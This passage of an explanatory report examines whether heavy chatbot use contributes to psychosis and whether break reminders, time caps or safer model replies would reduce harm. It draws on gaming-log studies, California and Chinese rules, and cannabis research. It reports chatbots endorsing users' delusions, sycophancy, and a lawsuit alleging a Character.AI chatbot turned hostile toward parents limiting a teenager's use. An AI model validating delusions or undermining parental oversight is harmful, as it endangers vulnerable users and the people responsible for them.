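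Video-game researchers have shown that part of this system works. For *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues worked with seven game publishers, which emailed their players survey invitations. Each invitation carried a coded version of the player's account number. Players who consented answered up to three surveys, two weeks apart. The publishers then sent the researchers the start and end times of those players' sessions, and the codes linked these times to the survey answers without names.

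The researchers analysed 38,935 active players with a version of the cross-lagged model that separates each person's usual level from temporary changes. They tested whether play in one fortnight affected well-being in the next. An extra hour a day was associated with a change of 0.03 points on a 13-point scale of mood (interval −0.09 to 0.16). Well-being also had little or no effect on later play. The quality of play was more clearly related to well-being than the amount. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues later studied 703 American adults who played Nintendo Switch games, and reported their main result in the paper's title, *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*.

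These findings do not apply to chatbots, but a similar study of chatbot users would face the same problems with recruitment and dropout. The publishers sent more than five million invitations, and fewer than one in a hundred led to a usable participant. At that rate, recruiting the 680,000 users needed to detect a doubled risk of psychosis would take about 90 million invitations, enough to invite a tenth of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The players who dropped out were less satisfied with their lives than those who stayed. When Vuorre and colleagues made different assumptions about the missing players' mood, the estimated effect changed direction.

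The researchers also excluded sessions longer than 10 hours (1.9% of the total) because some would have been logging errors. In a chatbot study, the same rule could remove the all-night conversations that matter most, so anyone running one would have to check whether messages continued throughout such a session before discarding it.

Confounders that changed during the six weeks could also have biased the model's estimates. For example, Vuorre and colleagues note that more free time might increase both play and later well-being, which would hide some harm. More frequent surveys could capture some of these changes. *Open Play*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, combined about 2,000 people's records from Nintendo Switch, Steam and Xbox with 12 weeks of surveys, including 30 daily ones. Chatbot researchers could similarly combine logs from several providers to see when someone had simply moved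 a conversation from one chatbot to another.

UCSF (2026) announced in January that its psychiatrists and researchers at Stanford University would compare patients' chatbot logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. The study was due to start later in the year, and there seems to have been no public update since the announcement. Because the patients are already ill, the study may be better suited to testing whether chatbots worsen an illness than whether they cause a first episode.

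Sarma told López González that he hopes to find markers in the logs that could predict a crisis. Companies could then restrict a user's access or alert a child's parents. Such a marker could be useful without being a cause of the crisis. For example, a sudden increase in messages at 3 a.m. might predict mania very well even if the person is awake because of the mania. To find out whether the messages also make the mania worse, the researchers would need to date the first symptoms and compare periods when the same patient used the chatbot more and less.

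*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities, along with borderline cases in which use looked worrying but nobody reported harm. The borderline cases would provide some of the comparisons that harm reports alone lack. Researchers would still need a random sample of ordinary users to estimate how much the risk changes with use.

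## Would limits on time or conversation length reduce harm?

Governments and chatbot companies have begun to restrict long conversations while researchers are still studying whether such conversations cause harm. The restrictions depend on different assumptions about how use affects risk. A daily cap makes sense if risk rises with each hour of use, or jumps at some point above the cap. The case for a reminder to take a break depends only on whether interrupting a long session helps.

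| Limit | In effect from | Applies to | Requirement or feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's break reminders | August 2025 | All users | A suggestion to take a break during long sessions |
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | All users | A notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human |
| Character.AI's age limit | November 2025 | Under-18s | No open-ended chat |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Users known to be minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human |
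| China's rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Users of services for emotional interaction | A reminder of time spent after every two hours |
| California's SB 1119 | July 2027 | Minors, unless a parent changes it | At most one hour per session and two hours a day |

### Reminders

An early version of SB 243 would have required reminders for every user, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final text requires them only for users the company knows are minors (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). New York's law also covers adults, but its required wording does not mention a break (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). The governor still described the notices as a way to "interrupt extended use" (Flack Broadcasting, *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*).

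Sources differ on who should get the two-hour reminder under China's rules. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) links it to users who show signs of dependence. In the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, it applies to anyone who uses a service continuously for more than two hours, and a separate sentence requires pop-up warnings for dependent users. The rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so someone could develop a delusion about physics while using a chatbot that isn't required to show the reminder.

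Session length triggers all these reminders. User A in the earlier example, who chatted from 1 a.m. to 4 a.m., would get China's reminder at 3 a.m. and New York's three-hour notice just as the session ended. User B, whose ten-minute sessions added up to more than twice as much time over the week, would get neither. None of the surveys or trials described so far found a threshold for harm at two or three hours.

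A notice that the chatbot is not human also assumes that users have forgotten this or never knew it. But Ms. A became delusional even though she understood how language models work, and someone who believes they have awakened a conscious AI already knows that it isn't human.

ChatGPT's reminder includes the question "is this a good time for a break?" (Kumar, 2025, *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break*). OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, so researchers would need to know which version each user saw. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that the company measures success by return visits, not session length. If a reminder ends what would have been a three-hour session after one hour, but the user comes back for two more one-hour sessions that evening, the longest session drops from three hours to one while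 total use stays at three hours.

### Caps for minors

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In the meantime it capped their chats at two hours a day and then lowered the cap in stages. A complete ban can be justified by the judgment that the risks of open-ended chat outweigh its benefits for minors, however those risks vary with the amount of use.

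California's SB 1119 is more specific about the amount of use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Its text deletes SB 243's three-hour break reminder (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). The deletion has no delayed start date, so it appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the new limits. California would then have no legal requirement for break reminders in the first half of 2027.

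The law does not define a session, so companies will have to decide how long a break must last before a new hour can start. The daily cap covers all of one company's companion chatbots but not those of its competitors. The law also sets no night-time limit. If companies count by calendar day, a teenager could chat from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. with a few short breaks and stay within the limits.

China's rules require providers to offer time limits in a special mode for minors but do not set a number of hours. They also ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, so the rules restrict the type of conversation as well as the amount.

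### Why a cap might not help

Even a strong association between heavy use and psychosis would not show that capping use prevents illness. If heavy use is only an early symptom, a cap would remove the symptom without treating the illness. Even if a chatbot did cause a delusion, the delusion may persist after the conversations stop. The effect of a cap also depends on what people do instead. Someone who sleeps may benefit, but someone who lies awake or opens another chatbot may not.

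Suppose 8,000 people use a chatbot for half an hour a day, 1,500 for an hour and a half, and 500 for five hours. A strict two-hour daily cap would affect only the last group and remove 1,500 of the 8,750 total daily hours. The table shows how many of the cases of harm caused by the chatbot the cap would prevent, assuming that harm depends only on current daily use.

| How the extra risk depends on daily use | Cases prevented |
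|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line from zero | 17% |
| Exists only above three hours | 100% |
| Is the same for everyone above one hour | 0% |
| Does not exist, because heavy use is only a symptom | None to prevent |

If half of the heaviest users spent the lost three hours on another company's equally risky chatbot, the first two figures would fall to 9% and 50%. Switching is easy, since most of the online workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study already used other chatbots.

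### What happens when people cut down

Patients who stop using cannabis after becoming psychotic do better than those who continue. A 2016 meta-analysis in *The Lancet Psychiatry* by Schoeler, Monk and colleagues pooled 24 studies of 16,565 people with psychosis. Those who continued using cannabis relapsed more than those who had stopped, though the difference was fairly small (standardised difference 0.28, interval 0.12 to 0.44). Those who had stopped relapsed about as much as non-users (0.02, interval −0.12 to 0.15).

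This fits the idea that stopping helps, but nobody assigned the patients to stop. Those who stopped may have had milder illnesses, more help from their families or a greater willingness to take medication. The comparison described earlier, between periods when the same patients were using and periods when they were not, accounts for some of these differences and also suggests that stopping helps.

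The CIRCLE trial in England randomly assigned 551 young people with early psychosis to treatment with or without shopping vouchers as a reward for cannabis-free urine tests. The vouchers did not delay patients' next admission to acute psychiatric care (hazard ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.76 to 1.40). They also had no clear effect on cannabis use, so the trial shows that a policy can fail to change behaviour, but not whether stopping cannabis would have helped.

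China's restrictions on video games may have failed in the same way. From 2019, minors could play online games for only 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed about seven billion hours of play in China from before and after the change and found no reduction in heavy play. Accounts were 14% more likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule than before it. However, the data did not identify which players were minors, so steady or growing play among adults could have hidden a fall among minors. The study also covered only part of the industry and predates the much stricter limits of 2021.

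Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks of near-total abstinence slightly reduced chatbot users' loneliness. They tested a far larger change than a reminder or a two-hour cap, and they did not measure psychosis.

A reminder at a fixed time is easy to test with logs. Suppose 2% of continuing sessions end in each minute just before the two-hour mark, and 10% end in the minute after the reminder. The reminder then prompted about 8 in 100 users to stop. To find out whether it reduced their use, researchers would have to count any later sessions that night, including those with other chatbots. A company could also randomly assign users to get a first reminder after one hour, after three hours or never, then compare the groups' total use and sleep. Morrin recommends supervised experiments that compare different ways of ending conversations and different levels of sycophancy.

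### Acting before the cause is known

In a 1965 lecture, Bradford Hill suggested that the evidence needed for action should depend on how much the action would burden people. Slight evidence could justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, he said, but only very strong evidence could justify making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoy. By that standard, a break reminder needs much less evidence than a ban.

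A reminder might need to prevent very few cases of psychosis for many people to think it worthwhile, given how severe psychosis is. Suppose 2% of a million users see a reminder each day and spend five seconds on it, or about 10,000 hours a year in total. If the million users develop psychotic disorders at the general rate of about 270 new cases a year, and reminders prevent 1% of those cases, each case prevented would take about 3,800 hours of interruption. But the 1% is invented, and a reminder that prevents no cases would still give lawmakers and companies the impression that they had dealt with the problem.

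Hard cut-offs carry greater risks. Morrin points to research on crisis lines, where callers often improve during a supportive conversation and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt their recovery. Morrin acknowledges that this doesn't show that a particular chatbot limit does harm, but a cap could end a conversation just as someone has mentioned suicide. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants became sadder when they were about to lose access to the chatbot, even though they had used it for only a few minutes a day. Lowering a cap over several weeks, as Character.AI did, is probably gentler than imposing it all at once.

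Limits would also deprive some people of help. The Danish records include patients who had used chatbots constructively, for information, informal therapy or company. Strict rules may also lead companies to withdraw services. Xinhua (2026) reports that three major Chinese AI platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced they were suspending their AI agent features shortly before China's rules took effect, though the report gives no reason.

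Limits can also cause conflict at home. In a lawsuit filed against Character.AI in December 2024, parents in Texas alleged that the chatbot responded with hostility towards them when they tried to restrict their teenager's use of it. A time limit would not have changed that reply, but SB 1119 addresses this risk separately by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from discouraging breaks or encouraging children to get around parental controls.

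### Fewer hours or safer replies?

Changing how a model replies can reduce exposure to validation far more than a cap on time or conversation length can. When Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-4o endorsed delusions in 36.7% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%. At those rates, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 would remove about 97% of the endorsements without shortening any conversation. A GPT-4o user would have to cut a three-hour session to about six minutes to get the same reduction.

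A 97% drop in endorsements of false beliefs may not reduce psychosis by 97%, since nobody has measured how strongly endorsements affect the risk. A better model also won't prevent lost sleep if the user still stays up until 4 a.m. Companies should change the replies first if chatbots do harm mainly by validating false beliefs, but time limits could help more, particularly at night, if the harm comes mainly from keeping people awake or away from friends.

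In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, people given a choice preferred the sycophantic chatbot, so a less sycophantic chatbot might shorten conversations even without a cap. The most attached users might also switch to a competitor.

Starting a new conversation can change how risky a chatbot's replies are, but the person may keep using it just as much. Longer conversation histories led GPT-5.4 to give somewhat worse replies, and Microsoft limited the length of Bing's chat sessions in 2023 for a similar reason. But some models responded more safely as signs of illness built up in the conversation, and starting over would remove those signs. A company would need to test its own model before deciding where to cut a conversation off.

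SB 1119 turns off memory between conversations by default, but users aged 16 or over may still return to a stored conversation. At User A's pace, two hours a day adds about 24,000 tokens, so a 17-year-old who kept returning to one conversation would fill GPT-4o's 128,000-token context window in less than six days without breaking the time limit. The law allows companies to limit conversation length as a safeguard but does not require it.

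Regulators can check time limits much more easily than the content of replies. They can see from a log whether a session lasted more than an hour, but SB 1119 also targets flattery "disproportionate to the context", which someone has to judge. Raters of the Human Line Project's reports agreed only moderately on whether a chatbot had validated someone's beliefs. Companies could therefore comply with a time limit while their models remained nearly as sycophantic as before.

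OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes retraining the default model, sending sensitive conversations to safer models and adding break reminders. If harm fell after these changes, a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate the effect of the reminders from that of the new replies. The company could isolate the reminders' effect by randomly assigning users of the same model to receive them or not.
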